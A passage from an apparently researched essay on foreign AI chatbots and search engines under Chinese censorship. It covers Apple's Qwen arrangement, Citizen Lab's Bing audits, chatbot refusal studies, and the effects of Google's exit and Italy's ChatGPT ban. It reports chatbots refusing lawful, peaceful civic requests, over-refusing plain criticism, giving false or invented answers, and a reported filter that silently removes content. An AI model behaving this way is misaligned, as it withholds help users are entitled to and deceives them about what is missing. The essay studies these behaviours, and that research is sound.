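Apple's arrangement is the hardest to judge, because its AI features are spread across the phone and several companies contribute to them. The features were still in testing on 1 December 2026, with a public release planned for that month, according to 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布* (2026). In *苹果选择千问，阿里AI拿到大结果*, the columnist 王 (2026) found from the filing that the registered provider is Apple's subsidiary in Shanghai. Apple is therefore presumably responsible to the regulator for the service, regardless of which company writes the filter.

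Users can see part of Alibaba's role in Apple Intelligence. They have to switch on Alibaba's Qwen, and Apple asks for consent before sending it a question, document or image, according to *Alibaba, Apple partner to bring Qwen to Apple Intelligence* (2026), an account of the companies' statements in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The writing feature called "Compose with ChatGPT" abroad is called "Compose with Qwen" in China. A user in Shanghai who sees that name can guess that the answer follows Chinese rules, but she can't tell from it when something is missing.

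MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025) relayed a report that Alibaba was building software for the phone to analyse and modify the output of Apple's own models, so that the government could have content filtered without the user knowing. AppleInsider added that Apple's AI features would switch off whenever an update was available, so that nobody could keep using an outdated filter. Apple may have changed these early 2025 plans, but in October 2026 Lautier's *Apple Intelligence en Chine* still described Alibaba as the supplier of the filter and reported that the government would have to approve every update to the models.

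It is still unclear which tasks Apple's own models handle and which Qwen handles. Lautier wrote that requests would go through Alibaba's models, while Apple describes its features as driven by its own models. Both accounts could be right if Apple's models rewrite and summarise text and Qwen answers general questions.

A filter on summaries would raise a problem that a filter on a chatbot doesn't. Suppose a cousin abroad emails the student in Chengdu a long family letter with one paragraph about 1989, and her phone's summary leaves that paragraph out. She never asked a political question, so she has no reason to suspect an omission. She still has the letter, but people use summaries to avoid reading the original. Nobody has shown that Apple's product does this, and a tester in China could easily check.

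Apple could drop Qwen, or all of its AI features, and still sell phones in China, but it would lose sales. China provides a significant share of its revenue, and the lack of AI features had been cited as one reason customers were choosing local brands, according to *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibabas support*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

The three questions give these answers for the services discussed so far:

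| Service | Does the user know something is missing? | Who chooses what is missing? | Can the firm stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for the public in the Emirates | Yes, if OpenAI keeps its promise | OpenAI, interpreting Emirati law | Yes, but it has much else at stake in Abu Dhabi |
| The Emirati government's version | Unknown | Unknown, but the government has most influence as the customer | As above |
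| Bing in China | In general terms at best | Microsoft, under official pressure | Yes, at some risk to its other business |
| LinkedIn in China, 2014–2021 | Authors of hidden profiles did, readers not necessarily | LinkedIn, under official pressure | Yes, and it did |
| Apple's AI features in China | They can see Qwen's name, but reportedly not the filter | Reportedly Alibaba and the government | Yes, at a cost in phone sales |

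ChatGPT in the Emirates looks best, though largely because of a promise. Apple's arrangement looks worst if the reports about the filter are right, because Apple would be putting its name on omissions that it neither chooses nor discloses. But people mostly use these features to tidy up photos and translate calls, so fewer people may depend on them for news or history.

### What a developer could offer instead

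**Disclosed omission** lets a developer keep the most control, because it still writes the answers and the notices. Users also learn that there is something to look for. The main danger is that the system has to recognise a forbidden topic to show a notice, and it may log who raised it. A developer that wants to protect its users would show the notice and keep no record, but a law like China's, which requires some reports to the authorities, may not allow this.

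A developer could also **leave politics out altogether**. Its chatbot would help with chemistry, code and cover letters, and decline political questions about any country. Users would get practical help without being told a false history, and would soon learn where the limits were. The developer would still control everything the chatbot writes, but the censor would gain some power over what counts as political. For example, a medical question about deaths in an epidemic becomes political if the government decides to hide the figures. Translating a novel set in 1989 would raise a similar problem. In China the plan might fail at the start, because a model that refuses every question about Chinese politics can't pass the recommended tests. LinkedIn's job app faced less difficulty because it listed vacancies and didn't have to answer questions.

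**Business-only access** means selling the model to companies for internal work, which China's rules for public chatbots don't cover. The companies' employees get a capable tool, but the public gets no access. The developer gives up some control over the model's behavior because customers write its instructions and can add filters. It can regain some control through contracts, for example by forbidding customers to build public chatbots that hide their omissions. It can also withdraw fairly easily, since declining to renew a contract doesn't take a service away from millions of people.

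Using **a local partner's model** gives the developer the least control of any option that keeps its name on the product. Users get a legal, fast service, perhaps with better privacy than the partner would offer alone (Apple's requests for consent are an example), but no better answers on forbidden subjects. The developer can still insist on a visible label and a right to change partners, but it would need both in writing before the launch, while the partner still wants the deal.

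The last option is **to release open weights**, so that people can run the model on their own machines. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss, the smaller of which runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The student in Chengdu could copy it from a friend's drive and ask about 1989 offline, so no company could filter or report her question. Albergotti expects governments to find such models harder to control as they become small enough for phones, especially if dissidents share versions whose answers challenge the government. But small models contain less information and make more mistakes, that information goes out of date, and the student needs a decent computer and some skill to run one.

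In return, the developer permanently gives up control of the model. A Chinese company can download it, train it to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, and apply for a licence. Others can also retrain a censored model to be more open, as the American search company Perplexity did in February 2025 when it released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that answers questions the original avoided. Whether users know that information is missing then depends on whose version they have.

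## What audits of censored search engines and chatbots find

A developer can promise to censor no more than the law requires, but outsiders can check that only by testing the product. In an audit, researchers ask several systems the same list of questions and sort the answers into categories. Asked how many people the army killed in Beijing in June 1989, one chatbot might decline to answer (a refusal), another might claim that nobody died (an error), and a third might give the range of estimates (an accurate answer). Slant is harder to code because someone has to decide what a fair account would include, so researchers often count only refusals and plain errors.

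An audit can't show by itself why a search engine or chatbot omits an event. An official may have demanded the omission, the company may have guessed what officials wanted, or the model may have learned from text that barely mentions the event. An audit also can't show what users learn, since most people never ask the auditor's questions, and some who get a false answer won't believe it.

### Bing and Baidu under the same law

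The engagement argument depends on a foreign censored service informing people better than its domestic competitors do. No foreign company is known to have a licensed chatbot of its own in China, so the closest test comes from search, where Bing has competed with Baidu since 2009. *Missing Links* (2023), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, compared Bing, Baidu, the Chinese search engine Sogou, and five Chinese social media and shopping sites.

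When a search returns nothing, the engine may have censored it, or there may be nothing to find. The researchers therefore wrote searches that should always find something. On Bing, they asked for pages containing either the word "microsoft" or a test phrase. Countless pages mention Microsoft, so an empty result meant that the phrase had triggered censorship. They also ran the search on Microsoft's website alone. If the first search returned results but this one didn't, Bing was limiting its results to an approved list of sites, which Citizen Lab calls soft censorship. When a long text triggered a restriction, a program removed pieces until only the words responsible were left, then tested those words twice more at hourly intervals.

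Citizen Lab ran this test on 505,903 words and phrases that researchers had already found on Chinese censorship lists. It discovered 60,774 distinct rules across the platforms, each a word or combination of words that triggers censorship. It separately tested the names of 18,863 well-known people from Wikipedia, so that the sample wouldn't include only names researchers expected the engines to censor.

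| What Citizen Lab measured | Bing | Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| Names restricted, out of 18,863 | 189 | 219 |
| Soft-censorship rules containing 习 (Xi) | 1 | 559 |
| Approved sites for a restricted name | 92 | About 70 or 301, depending on the name |
| Web pages affected by political and religious rules | More | Fewer |
| Web pages affected by all rules | Slightly fewer | Slightly more |

Bing restricted fewer names and had fewer rules, but its rules were broader. Many of Baidu's 559 rules targeted particular puns on President Xi Jinping's name or insults to him, while a single Bing rule covered every search containing the character for his surname. To compare the reach of the rules, Citizen Lab counted the web pages that contained each rule's words. By that count, Bing had broader political and religious censorship, while Baidu had broader censorship of pornography, illegal goods and other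 crime. Citizen Lab concluded that Baidu might be the better choice for people seeking political or religious information.

The page count is a rough guide, though. The character 习 also appears in the everyday Chinese words for "study" and "habit", so the count includes vast numbers of pages unrelated to the president. If Bing restricted every search with that character, it also restricted ordinary searches containing those words. But the count exaggerates the rule's effect if Bing made exceptions, which is possible because the characters around a phrase sometimes changed how Bing treated it. For example, "89 Tiananmen" and "1989 Tiananmen" triggered soft censorship but "989 Tiananmen" didn't. Citizen Lab also tested Bing through a connection in China but Baidu from Toronto. If Baidu is more lenient with visitors from abroad, the comparison understates how much it censors users in China.

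The lists of approved sites don't depend on the page count, and Baidu's were longer on average. But nearly every site on either engine's lists was a state-approved news outlet or belonged to the party or the government, so a reader may learn nothing more about 1989 from a longer list.

A student in Chengdu who searched Bing for "1989 Tiananmen" would have got results only from approved sources. Bing was slightly better than Baidu by some of Citizen Lab's measures and slightly worse by others, but none suggests that Bing gave people much more political information. Microsoft told Fox News that it had "not yet been able to fully analyze the findings".

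Other tests of American companies in China had similar results. In 2006, Human Rights Watch tested 25 keywords and 25 web addresses by hand and found that Baidu and Yahoo were the most censored search engines, according to Citizen Lab's review of earlier work. *Bing Bests Baidu Censorship*, from the censorship monitoring group GreatFire, described Xia Chu's 2014 finding that Bing censored a vast amount of material hosted inside China that Baidu did not. Citizen Lab later compared translation tools and found that Bing's was more censored in China than Baidu's or Tencent's, Rest of World reported. A mention of President Xi was enough to block the whole translation.

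Experts told Rest of World that Chinese technology firms have a motive to censor less severely, which may help explain why a foreign company would censor more than a domestic one. One likely reason is that a company with most of its users in China loses more when crude rules make its product worse, so it has reason to pay staff to write narrower ones. Microsoft has a small share of Chinese search and a larger business to protect there, so a blunt rule that keeps officials happy may cost it little.

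After GreatFire complained, Microsoft removed some of Bing's censorship rules. In those cases, it had apparently been censoring more than it had to. This weakens the defence that the company was only obeying the law, but it also gives defenders of staying an argument, since campaigners in the West can embarrass Microsoft more easily than they can embarrass Baidu.

The same incentives would apply to a foreign chatbot. Its developer would be responsible for its answers, would have to guess what officials forbid, and would have little to gain from assuming they allow more. But the sizes of the differences between search engines don't carry over to chatbots, which are harder to censor consistently. A model trained abroad might have learned a good deal about 1989, and a filter would have to catch that information in every possible wording. So a foreign chatbot could turn out more informative than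 its Chinese competitors even if Bing wasn't.

### Refusals and false answers from Chinese chatbots

Audits of Chinese models help show what people would have if foreign developers stayed away. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine widely used models, four Chinese and five American. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the state had blocked individually. Thirty of the questions were on less sensitive topics, for comparison. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

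When the researchers asked in Chinese, the results were as follows:

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China, 2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China, 2025) | About 36% | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China, 2023) | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (China, 2023) | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% |

CEIAS, an institute for Asian studies in central Europe, summarised these results as refusal rates of 30 to 60 percent for Chinese models, a range that excludes ChatGLM's lower rate. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before China's rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023. Its low refusal rate is consistent with the rules causing later models to refuse more, but one model is not enough to establish that.

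Refusal rates alone give a misleading ranking of these models. BaiChuan refused most often, but it was completely wrong no more often than the American models. DeepSeek refused far less than BaiChuan and was wrong much more often than any American model. For a reader who knows nothing about the subject, DeepSeek's errors could do more harm than BaiChuan's refusals.

Some false answers rejected the premise of the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Other answers were evasive. One reply to a question about internet censorship described managing the internet lawfully to create a "clean space" and did not mention the national firewall. Some answers were invented. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese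 scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

The cause of that last answer is unclear, but the model had probably seen little about Liu in its training data and made something up, as models from every country do. A developer is unlikely to have trained it to say that. If the training data did lack information about Liu, decades of censorship contributed to the error by removing him from the Chinese internet, even if nobody at the company decided to hide him.

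Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. BaiChuan's answers averaged 172 characters. But length is a weak sign of censorship, because it doesn't reliably show how much information an answer contains.

Pan and Xu considered whether training data or weaker technology could explain the differences between Chinese and American models. If Chinese-language training data were the main cause, a model should do much better in English. Every model they tested in both languages refused less in English, but language made less difference than the model's country of origin. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on less sensitive questions, which a general lack of ability wouldn't explain. Pan and Xu think companies are restricting political answers to comply with the rules, though they acknowledge their study can't prove it.

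The rates also may not describe the models people in China use today, because Pan and Xu compiled their questions in June 2023 and the newest models they tested date from 2025.

### The same request about China and about Canada

A chatbot can also help people act, for instance by drafting a petition or planning a meeting. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of help in 2026 with newer models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao from China and GPT, Claude and Gemini from the United States.

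The researchers first checked whether Chinese models are especially reluctant about politics or just cautious in general. They matched 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections and suppressing opposition, with 58 harmful non-political ones of similar severity, on subjects such as cybercrime. They then calculated how much more often Chinese models refused the political requests than American models did, and subtracted the same difference for the non-political requests. This gave an estimated extra reluctance about politics of 18.4 percentage points.

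That difference comes from only eight models, four from each country. To test how easily chance could produce it, the researchers tried all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight models "Chinese". About a quarter of the labellings gave a difference at least as large as the real one (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models, the estimate fell to −0.9 points. So this comparison doesn't show that Chinese models as a group are especially restrictive about politics. It is also an odd measure of censorship, because most people would want a model to refuse to help rig an election.

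The researchers' second experiment is much more informative. They wrote 216 requests, as if from ordinary citizens, for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in the place names and the government mentioned. Kimi offered a practical plan when asked to help organise a petition in Canada, but when the researchers changed the cities to Chinese ones, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

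| Share of English requests refused | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Since each model received all three versions, its general level of caution can't explain why it refused more often when the request concerned China. The fictional places also rule out the possibility that the models refuse whenever a request names a city. American models also refused more requests about China, though far fewer than Chinese models did. Their developers may have trained them to be careful where political activity could get a user arrested, but the experiment doesn't show whether that is the reason.

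The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people. They refused 32.6 percent of requests to research or write something alone and 59.7 percent of requests to bring people together. This held even for activity that supported the government, where refusals rose from 23.6 to 53.7 percent. Earlier studies of Chinese social media had similarly found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets.

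Chatbots seem to draw the line less carefully than those censors did. The Chinese models refused 42 percent of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, even though some of those requests concerned foreign or fictional governments. The models refused these requests even though they could tell criticism from organising. When the researchers asked them only to classify the requests, three of the four did so without refusing, and they correctly labelled 95 percent of the criticism as not involving organising. The companies may be making their models refuse too much because an answer could get them into trouble with the regulator, while an unnecessary refusal only annoys a user.

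If that is right, a foreign developer could in principle censor less than its Chinese competitors without breaking any rule, by refusing only what the state objects to. The argument for engagement depends on this kind of gap between what Chinese companies censor and what the state requires. But Microsoft was in a similar position with Bing, and its censorship rules were often less targeted than Baidu's.

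Most of these figures come from requests in English. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between refusal rates for China and for foreign countries shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20. Whether a request involved organising still made about as much difference as before. The smaller gap makes the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were, because 23 percent of their political answers were deflections, compared with 2 percent in English, and a count of refusals alone would miss these. The Chinese results are preliminary, since the researchers had not yet settled disagreements between the two AI systems that coded the answers.

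### Hosted services and downloaded models

A chatbot may refuse because its developer trained it to or because a separate filter blocked the answer. Neither Pan and Xu's refusal rates nor Liu and colleagues' distinguish between these causes. Liu and colleagues counted a request as refused when the provider's content filter blocked it, as Qwen's sometimes did.

The difference matters to anyone who downloads a model, because only the trained refusals come with it. Liu and colleagues also tested two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Together they refused 36.8 percent of requests about China and 22.2 percent of those about foreign countries. This suggests that some of the extra refusals on China come from the models themselves. But the figures combine an American model with a Chinese one, so they don't show how many of those extra refusals came from Qwen.

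In a better test, researchers would run a Chinese open-weight model on their own machine, put the same questions to the company's app from inside China, and count the answers that the downloaded copy gave but the app withheld. They would need to confirm that both used the same version. The results would also matter to foreign companies, because a company that builds a product on a Chinese model can leave out the filter but still gets any restrictions the developer trained into the model.

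### Spillover from Bing to users in North America

Critics of censored services also worry that the restrictions will spill over to users elsewhere. The best-documented case is again Bing. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) examined autosuggestions, the searches Bing proposes as someone types. In December 2021, Citizen Lab tested 97,698 names in Latin letters and 7,186 in Chinese characters, all from Wikipedia. It counted a name as censored if Bing's own data showed at least 35 searches for it in the previous six months but Bing never suggested it, even when someone typed it in full.

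Bing censored 32 names written in Chinese characters under its settings for English speakers in the United States. Thirty of them were politically sensitive in China, compared with 11 of 120 uncensored names that the researchers picked at random. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Bing censored 641 of the names in Latin letters, but 436 of these were connected with pornography or nudity, and only 11 were sensitive in Chinese politics. The 11 included Xi Jinping, Liu Xiaobo and "Tank Man", the unidentified man who stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. So few political names could easily be a coincidence, so the researchers looked only at Chinese names written in Latin letters. All eight that Bing censored were politically sensitive, compared with 18 of 120 that it didn't censor, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

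In May 2022, Citizen Lab typed every day of the year into Bing under its American settings. Only "june fourth", the date of the 1989 massacre, produced no suggestions.

The effect on Americans was limited because Bing withheld suggestions, not search results. Suggestions do influence what people look up, though. At the time, a fault made Bing suggest "hillary clinton-age", with a hyphen. Over about six months, people searched for that phrase 13,710 times, compared with 10,212 times for the same words with a space. The restrictions also affected people who had never chosen Bing, because the Windows start menu and the search engine DuckDuckGo used its suggestions.

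Citizen Lab knew of no law that would require this censorship in the United States or Canada. It found that Bing's American suggestions closely resembled those in the international version of its Chinese service, so the two may have shared data or filters. If so, the censorship would be an engineering accident, which is how Microsoft had explained a similar episode earlier in 2021, when Bing's image search stopped showing results for "tank man" in the United States and elsewhere. Outside testers can't establish whether anyone intended the censorship.

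Apple's service for engraving text on its devices had the same problem as Bing. In earlier work, Citizen Lab found that Apple's filter for political engravings in mainland China also affected Hong Kong and Taiwan, although no written law there required it.

These cases suggest that regional settings may not confine a chatbot's censorship to one country. A developer could filter a shared model's answers only in the country that demands it, or train a separate censored copy for that country. Either approach should protect users elsewhere if it works as designed, but Bing also had separate settings for each country, and restrictions meant for China still appeared in the United States. The risk would be greater if a developer trained the refusals into a model it used everywhere, because it would have no uncensored version to fall back on.

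People outside China who use a Chinese model can already get politically restricted answers. Chinese models refused many of Pan and Xu's questions in English, though fewer than when the same questions were asked in Chinese. If China's rules caused these refusals, they are spillover from those rules. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if an American developer offered a censored version of its own chatbot in China, because that developer would presumably try to keep the censored version separate from the one it offers elsewhere.

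### State media in the training data

Chinese censorship can also affect foreign chatbots that have never complied with it. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Models are trained partly on state-controlled media, and Liu and colleagues, summarising the same research, note that this can make a model describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably.

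This could happen without any instruction to censor. Suppose a developer collects all the Chinese text it can find about a provincial leader. State newspapers have published thousands of admiring articles about him, and censors have deleted most of the critical posts. A model trained on what remains will probably describe him kindly in Chinese. In English, the model can also draw on foreign reporting and may give a more critical answer.

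This finding shows that a developer can stay out of China and still pass on some of the state's preferred views. It doesn't show that offering a deliberately censored chatbot there would make answers worse elsewhere, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered one that could have affected its other services. To avoid passing on those views, a developer has to correct its training data or test its answers in Chinese, wherever it sells the product.

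The finding also makes it less clear what counts as an uncensored service. The student in Chengdu who reaches a foreign chatbot will probably ask her question in Chinese, and she may get a milder answer than someone who asks in English. The foreign chatbot would still be much less likely than a Chinese model to refuse to answer her.

### Putting numbers into the formula

In the formula for the engagement argument, *a*, *d* and *u* are the shares of sensitive questions that the censored foreign service, the domestic services and the uncensored services answer accurately. These audits provide the most evidence about *d*. In Pan and Xu's tests in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of questions and was completely wrong on about 22 percent. That leaves 42 percent, or about 50 percent if the error rate covers only the questions it answered. The same calculation gives 31 to 37 percent for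 BaiChuan and about 82 percent for the early version of ChatGLM.

These figures are best read as upper limits. An answer could leave out a great deal and still not count as "completely inaccurate" if it included the main facts, and the 30 less sensitive questions probably raised the scores. The figures also vary so much between models that *d* depends heavily on which chatbot people use. The experiment by Liu and colleagues doesn't narrow the range, because it measured whether models would assist with political activity, not whether they answered questions accurately.

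The American models that Pan and Xu tested rarely refused and were completely wrong 6 to 10 percent of the time, which would put *u* at about 90 percent or a little higher. That is also an upper limit, for the same reasons. It doesn't account for the milder answers that some American models give in Chinese. More importantly, *u* should include only answers that reach people in the country, and research tests don't measure how often a connection from Chengdu would fail.

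Nobody has measured *a* for a chatbot, because no foreign chatbot is licensed in China. The nearest substitute is Bing, but Citizen Lab counted Bing's censorship rules and the pages they affected, not the share of its results that were accurate. Apple's AI features in China could offer another test, but only where Apple's own model writes the answer. If Qwen writes it, the test would measure *d* again.

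If DeepSeek were the typical domestic alternative, a foreign chatbot that answered half of these questions accurately would be no worse and perhaps somewhat better. It would need to be more accurate than that if it also drew people away from uncensored services, and the audits don't measure how many would switch.

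## What happened when services left or were cut off

Audits of a service's answers don't measure what users lose when it disappears. Economists have tried to measure that loss in mainland China, which lost Google's search engine in stages after 2010, and in Italy, which lost ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. These cases help test the engagement argument's claims that people would have less without the service and that something at least as bad would replace it.

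### How researchers measure the loss

A sudden exit or block can serve as a natural experiment because some people depended on the service far more than others and none had time to prepare, although they weren't randomly assigned to lose it. Researchers compare how outcomes changed for heavy and light users, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose firms that relied on Google filed ten patents a year before it left and eight afterwards, while similar firms that hardly used it went from ten to eleven. The estimated effect is a loss of three patents a year, because filings fell by two at the firms that relied on Google and rose by one at the others.

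The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if Google had stayed. That assumption fails if another event at the same time affected one group more, and Google's exit coincided with several other changes. In January 2010, after a cyberattack from China and the discovery that hackers were breaking into human rights activists' accounts, Google decided to stop censoring its Chinese results. In March it began redirecting Google.cn users to its Hong Kong servers. The Chinese government blocked the Hong Kong site on 30 March, and Google ended the redirect on 30 June, according to the timeline in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024).

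Accounts differ on how much access to Google search remained. VoxChina's *Panda Games* describes it as blocked from 2010 onwards. Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, date the sudden loss of access to 1 June 2014. In their summary, they describe Google as having only become less popular in the years before. Some people could probably still reach it between 2010 and 2014, with difficulty.

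Studies of Google's 2010 exit from China measure the combined effect of the company's refusal to censor and the government's response. If the government had left Google's Hong Kong site alone, users would have exchanged a censored search engine for an uncensored one.

### What China lost with Google

Google had about 40 percent of the Chinese search market at the end of 2009, and Baidu had nearly all the rest. Baidu was therefore a ready replacement, but not an equally good one for every purpose. In *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, Kong, Lin and colleagues studied how Google's exit affected inventions. They compared Chinese firms that had cited foreign patents before the exit with firms that hadn't, because they expected the first group to need foreign information more. After the exit, the first group produced fewer and less influential patents than the second. They also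 cited fewer foreign patents. The effect was larger in industries where foreign technology dominated, and among firms with few other sources of foreign information.

An online appendix to *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* illustrates the problem with a search for an American patent number. Google returned pages about the patent, while Baidu returned a parcel-tracking result one time and a currency conversion another. The appendix also repeats the analysis with 2012 as the date of the exit, using 4,146 yearly observations of firms. There, firms that had cited foreign patents had about 29 percent fewer patents than the comparison predicts, and about 38 percent fewer citations to them. Inventors who work for no firm or institution also filed fewer successful patent applications if they had relied on foreign patents.

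The researchers controlled for anything that affected a whole industry or province in a given year, such as a provincial subsidy for patents. They couldn't rule out other changes that particularly affected firms with foreign connections. For example, a firm that depends on foreign technology may also suffer when relations with foreign suppliers get worse, whatever search engine it uses.

Zheng and Wang studied the Chinese government's 2014 block of Google rather than the company's own exit. They compared patents that inventors in China had filed in the United States with similar patents from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, the inventors in China drew on ideas closer to their own fields, and the economic value of their inventions fell by about 8 percent, or $57,000. Inventors with many collaborators were less affected, presumably because they could ask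 colleagues. Because the government imposed the block, the study is evidence of how losing Google affected inventors, but it doesn't show how a company's decision to withdraw affects users.

Hussinger and Palladini measured how Google's departure from mainland China affected academic economists, who need little equipment beyond a computer. They followed 1,141 economists at mainland universities and 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan from 2007 to 2017. After Google left, the mainland economists published about 28 percent less than the comparison predicts, when credit for joint papers is divided among co-authors, and received about 30 percent fewer citations. Publications fell less, by about 20 percent, for those with co-authors abroad. That fits the explanation that the economists had lost access to information, since co-authors abroad could still send them papers.

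Some of their results fit less well with Google's exit as the cause. Output fell in the first year, although economics journals often take many months to accept a paper. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that authors needed Google to answer reviewers' late requests, and they found no fall among economists who had published in the leading journals, where review takes longer. But that check used only about 300 observations. Output fell most, by nearly 40 percent, among the economists whose earlier work had been cited most, and those at elite universities did no better than the rest. Any change around 2010 in how mainland universities hired or rewarded economists would also look like an effect of Google's exit.

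The study closest to politics, *Internet searching and stock price crash risk* (Xu, Xuan and Zheng, 2021), compared companies that investors had often looked up on Google with companies they had rarely looked up there. A share price can crash when managers hide bad news for a long time and it then comes out all at once. After Google left China, the risk of such a crash rose by 19 percent for the companies often looked up, and by more for companies likely to be hiding something. Share prices also reacted 36 percent more strongly to negative posts online. In RMIT University's *Restricting internet searches causes stock market instability*, Zheng explained that Google was more likely than its Chinese rivals to show foreign news sites, while the rivals favoured flattering pages from sites inside China.

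| Study | Event | Groups compared | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Google's exit, 2010 | Chinese firms that had and hadn't cited foreign patents | Fewer patents (about 29% fewer if the event is dated to 2012) |
| Hussinger and Palladini | Google's exit, 2010 | Economists in mainland China, and in Hong Kong and Taiwan | 28% fewer publications |
| Xu and colleagues | Google's exit, 2010 | Companies often and rarely looked up on Google | 19% higher risk of a share price crash |
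| Zheng and Wang | State block, 2014 | Inventors in China and in five nearby economies | 8% lower value of inventions |

These percentages measure different things, so a larger one doesn't mean that a group suffered more. But all four studies found a loss, each in a different group, so a single coincidence is less likely to explain the results.

The results support the engagement argument on one point, which is that people missed the service they lost in 2010 even though it was already censored. Google's censored search engine hid pages about the 1989 killings, but it could find American patents when Baidu couldn't. Hussinger and Palladini cite earlier writers who believed that Google kept showing some foreign pages it was supposed to remove. If so, some of the benefit came from incomplete censorship, which a stricter regulator could have ended.

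But none of the researchers asked whether people in China knew less about politics after Google left. A critic could accept all their figures and reply that helping people find patents was never the objection to Google's service. A foreign chatbot entering China now would also face stronger competition than Google did in 2006, because Chinese developers have good models. Users therefore probably lose less practical help when a foreign developer stays away than these studies suggest.

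### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 because it thought OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models. It lifted the ban four weeks later. The case shows what happened when people suddenly lost a chatbot they had begun to use, but it can't show how people respond to political censorship, because Italy is a democracy and the dispute was about privacy.

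The case also shows the risk of relying on early results. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported within three weeks of the ban that it had cut Italian programmers' output by about half for two working days. The study compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The estimate covered only releases, meaning finished versions of software that others can download, by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. These programmers had a 2.4 percent chance of publishing a release on a given day, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for programmers who listed no organisation.

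A year later, the same two economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at several kinds of work. This time they found no overall change among experienced programmers, though these programmers got slightly less routine work done. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to record any work on GitHub for two working days after the ban, and the quality of their work rose too. The economists attribute this to ChatGPT often giving wrong answers about code in early 2023 and beginners being slow to notice. They cite an experiment in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time.

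Others who studied the ban found losses. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7 percent just after the ban began. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts. A quiet month for company news wouldn't explain the difference, because it would have affected both groups.

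Some Italians got round the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks rose, as did use of Tor, software that hides where a connection comes from. Users in China had reacted similarly when the state blocked Instagram. In Italy the searches fell back once ChatGPT returned. If programmers were among those who got round the ban, the estimates above understate how much losing ChatGPT completely would have harmed them. But the fall in AI use among analysts suggests that many professionals didn't try to get round it, or that their employers wouldn't let them.

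The model had been public for four months when Italians lost access to it, and GitHub's programming assistant stayed available throughout. People who had built their work around a chatbot for years and then lost every good one might suffer much more than the Italians did.

### Scientists who used ChatGPT where it was unavailable

For China, the best evidence comes from the way scientists write. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) took scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT existed and had it polish copies of them. They trained a program to tell the originals from the copies by their wording, since early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more often than scientists did. They then ran the program on preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them.

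In roughly the first two months after ChatGPT's release, when it was the only well-known chatbot of its kind, the program detected no significant difference in use between countries with and without legal access. After that, use grew faster in the countries without legal access. By August 2023, the program flagged about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of those from countries with legal access. No major Chinese chatbot was open to the general public until the end of that month, so the scientists in China were probably using ChatGPT. The program also flagged between 2 and 4.5 percent of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, which gives a rough idea of its error rate, and this rate was similar for both groups of countries.

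Scientists in China have more reason to want help with English than scientists in Britain do, so higher use in restricted countries doesn't mean that restrictions increase use. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was still higher in the restricted ones, but only by about 2 percentage points. Demand may differ even among those countries, so the study can't show how many Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT if it had been freely available. It does show that the restrictions of 2023 didn't come close to stopping them from using it.

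These scientists were unusually likely to find a way to get access. They had a professional reason to publish in English and could use the tool for every paper they wrote. Someone mildly curious about 1989 has less reason to look for access. The study also measured use of the tool for abstracts, not for political questions. Scientists who got access for their writing could easily have asked about politics too, but nobody knows how many did.

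### After OpenAI's block of 2024
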